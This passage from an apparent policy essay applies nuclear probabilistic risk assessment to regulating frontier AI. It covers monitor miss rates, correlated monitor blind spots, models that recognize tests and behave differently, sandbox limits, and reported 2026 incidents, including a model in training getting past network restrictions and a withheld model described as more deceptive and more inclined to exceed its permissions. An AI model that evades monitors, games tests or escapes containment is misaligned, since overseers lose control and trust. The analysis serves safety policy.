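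A regulator could divide this figure by the size of a catastrophe to find how often a catastrophe of that size would be tolerable. The last column gives extra weight to large accidents, using the formula the ACRS proposed in 1980.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Tolerable chance per year | With the ACRS weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 1 in 235 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 340,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 26,000 |
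| 34 million | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 6 million |
| 340 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 100 million |

Few people would accept a 1 in 235 chance each year of an accident that killed 40,000. The 0.1 percent rule was designed for individuals living near a plant and does not determine how much weight a country should give to losing many people at once. The weighting is one answer, but it makes the limit 8 to 50 times stricter, and testing a model cannot show whether that choice is right.

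If the regulator nonetheless chooses the second row, it allows a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of a catastrophe that kills 340,000 people. If ten frontier models share this allowance equally, each is allowed a 1 in 20,000 chance per year. By the rule used for failed scrams, one model would have to operate for 60,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95 percent confidence, from experience alone, that it meets this limit.

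The developer could instead test the steps leading to the catastrophe. Suppose the model performs a billion tasks a year, and a catastrophe happens only if the model attempts a seriously harmful action and the monitoring system misses it.

| Step | Test result | Highest rate consistent with it | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model attempts a harmful action | None in 1 million test tasks | 1 in 333,000 tasks | 3,000 |
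| Monitoring misses the attempt | None in 3,000 staged attempts | 1 in 1,000 attempts | 3 |

Multiplying two upper limits is pessimistic, since both rates are unlikely to be that high. But even these impressive test results can't rule out three missed attempts a year. To stay within the limit, at most one in 60,000 missed attempts could lead to the catastrophe. Supporting that rate directly would take 180,000 realistic trials without a failure.

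Nobody can run such trials, so the developer would have to argue that the model cannot reach anything capable of killing so many people, or that other safeguards would stop it. Tests can support parts of that argument, but most of the claimed safety would come from the design and from assumptions about the outside world. A regulator should examine the design and those assumptions more closely than the final probability.

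### Testing the comparison

The calculation above resembles nuclear PRA, but a nuclear analyst has failure records for thousands of pumps and valves. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that researchers cannot divide a modern AI model into parts with known functions and failure rates. Its behavior develops during training, and nobody designs it piece by piece. Failure data are easier to obtain for the safeguards around the model, such as access controls, alarms and shutdown software, so PRA is better suited to those safeguards than to the model itself.

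The assumption that failures are independent is also harder to defend for AI. Thousands of copies of one model have the same flaws, so running more copies is like installing more of the relays that all stuck at Kahl. A monitoring system built from the same model, or trained on similar data, may miss the same attempts. If one attempt in 100 were of a type that the monitor could not detect, the number missed in the example would rise from 3 a year to about 33. The 3,000 staged attempts would not reveal this if the testers had not thought to include that type. The NRC's remedy after Salem, equipment that works in a different way, is promising here too, but developers would have to show that their monitors really differ.

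A reactor also stays much the same for decades, so its past record helps predict how it will perform next year. AI models change within months. In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after releasing its predecessor. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal account in which the company's head of safety systems said that the new model was more deceptive than the old one and more inclined to go beyond what it was permitted to do. The older model's record would have made the newer one look better than it was. Even a model that stays the same can become more dangerous if its owner gives it new tools.

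The closest thing to a containment building for AI is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts what a model can reach. A sandbox can limit harm without anyone predicting exactly what the model will do. But while a reactor does its useful work inside the containment, companies sell agents for their ability to use email, websites and other software, so much of the barrier disappears when the product is released.

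Nuclear regulators have an agreed unit of exposure, the reactor-year. For AI, analysts could count models, copies, hours or tasks. If a developer has one serious incident in a year while running ten models on a billion tasks, the rate is one per ten model-years or one per billion tasks. If it runs the same ten models on three billion tasks the next year, the expected number of incidents is one by the first rate and three by the second. Regulators need to choose a unit before they can compare two developers or tell whether safety is improving.

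The most serious difference is that an AI model, unlike a pump, may recognize a test and behave differently during it. If a model recognizes nine tests in ten and behaves well in all of those, only 100,000 of the million test tasks in the example show how it ordinarily behaves, and the upper limit on harmful attempts rises tenfold. Testing can also miss abilities. Wisakanto and colleagues note that a failed attempt to make a model do something dangerous does not prove that the model cannot do it.

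Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing AI risk to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. People who misuse AI can also look for its weak points. The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals because it could not measure the risk. It instead specifies an attacking force, called the design-basis threat, that each plant must be able to resist. The nuclear precedent for handling misuse and deliberate evasion by a model, which are among the main concerns about AI, is therefore a fixed design requirement rather than a probability estimate.

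### The 2026 incidents as precursors

Several events in 2026 gave researchers better evidence than imagined accidents could provide. In July OpenAI reported failures during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), its tests before deployment had not captured them. The company paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

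Also in July, a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI led to a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some training and held back its largest planned run while it strengthened its controls. On September 20, a model in training got past network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

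These events fit the Oak Ridge idea of a precursor because an agent acted outside its authorization and at least one safeguard failed. Estimating the frequency of catastrophes from them is much harder than it was for reactors. Oak Ridge knew which cooling systems a reactor still had and roughly how often they failed, but analysts have no comparable list of what would keep an agent's unauthorized internet access from leading to a catastrophe. If three incidents a year each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, we would expect about one catastrophe every 330 years. If the chance were one in a million, we would expect one every 330,000 years. Analysts cannot tell from the incidents alone which figure is closer.

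They are more useful for finding weaknesses. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and it extended monitoring to most uses of its frontier models. The September incident came only weeks after the company began tightening its network controls. This supports the NRC staff's argument about Kahl that repairing one hidden defect does not show how many remain. The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is contrary evidence, because tests revealed the model's problems before release.

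A rise in reported incidents would also be hard to interpret. It could mean that agents were becoming more dangerous, that people were using them more, or that monitors were catching events they used to miss. Oak Ridge could screen more than 19,000 reports because plant owners had to file them. A similar system for AI would need common rules on what to report, including failures that caused no harm. It would also need a way to warn other developers, since the warning from Davis-Besse never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi, and it could take on some of this work.

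### Numbers, judgment and fixed requirements

Developers should set numerical limits now because they accept some risk whether they state it or not. Koessler and colleagues imagine a company that, by releasing a model, accepts a 0.01 percent increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon. A limit set in advance would make it harder for the company to decide afterward that whatever risk it found was acceptable. It would also let engineers choose the cheapest effective safeguard. Wisakanto and colleagues add that when the possible harm is global, even a very rough estimate can justify precautions.

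A numerical limit on risk creates an incentive to produce low estimates. At Davis-Besse, one adjustment and some rounding reduced the estimated risk by more than half. A policymaker who wants numerical limits should therefore ask for the total risk across all paths, with its range, and have a second team with the same access repeat the work. Researchers could also predict how often countable events will happen, such as agents exceeding their permissions in the next month. If those predictions are wrong by a factor of ten, policymakers have little reason to trust the same team's estimate that a catastrophe will happen once in 20,000 years.

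Koessler and colleagues would use numbers to inform decisions but not determine them, as the NRC did with its safety goals. This is the most defensible use of the present estimates, but it allows a company to cite a favorable number and dismiss an unfavorable one as too uncertain. Policymakers could guard against this by asking developers to record, before testing, which results would stop a training run or release. They could also ask how large an error in the estimate would reverse the decision, and whether the ranking of dangers changes when another team uses different assumptions.

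Fixed design requirements avoid most of the probability estimates. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that the responsible approach is to train frontier models with no live internet access. It also describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can limit the harm. IT之家 reports that a new control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. Under an AI version of the single-failure rule, a developer might have to show that the remaining safeguards would hold if a model tried to escape and one safeguard had already failed.

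An inspector can check such rules, but they cover only the dangers foreseen by whoever wrote them. For example, a ban on internet access during training gives no protection once an agent is released to use the internet. Policymakers who prefer this approach could ask for tests with each safeguard switched off in turn, measurements of how long it takes to stop a model in practice, and the results of outsiders' attempts to get past the safeguards. They should also ask whether any single fault could disable several safeguards.

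A related proposal would limit AI capability. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December. The limits would be relaxed as confidence in safety methods grows, and would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements in reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures. The NRC's staff excluded the naval reactors' record in 1978 for the same reason, and a regulator should want a measure that others can reproduce.

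Others think the nuclear comparison is misleading, or that rules based on it would hold back useful technology. A power reactor makes electricity, which other plants can also supply, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. The same skill that helps an attacker find a software flaw helps the software's owner fix it. A limit based only on harm could therefore block a model that prevents more harm than it causes, much as Judge Williams feared that a costly safety rule could cause deaths by shutting down power plants. Altman and Brockman also argue that competition gives users more choice and limits the concentration of power. OpenAI says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, which it accepted without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. That disadvantage is an argument against leaving safety to voluntary restraint, but it also shows that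 precautions can set a developer back.

These objections also need evidence. Policymakers could ask how much a model adds to what people can do with existing tools, what benefits a delay would postpone, and which safeguards have slowed development without catching any problems. Those who reject PRA for AI could show that another method, using only what the developers knew beforehand, would have predicted the failures of July and September 2026.
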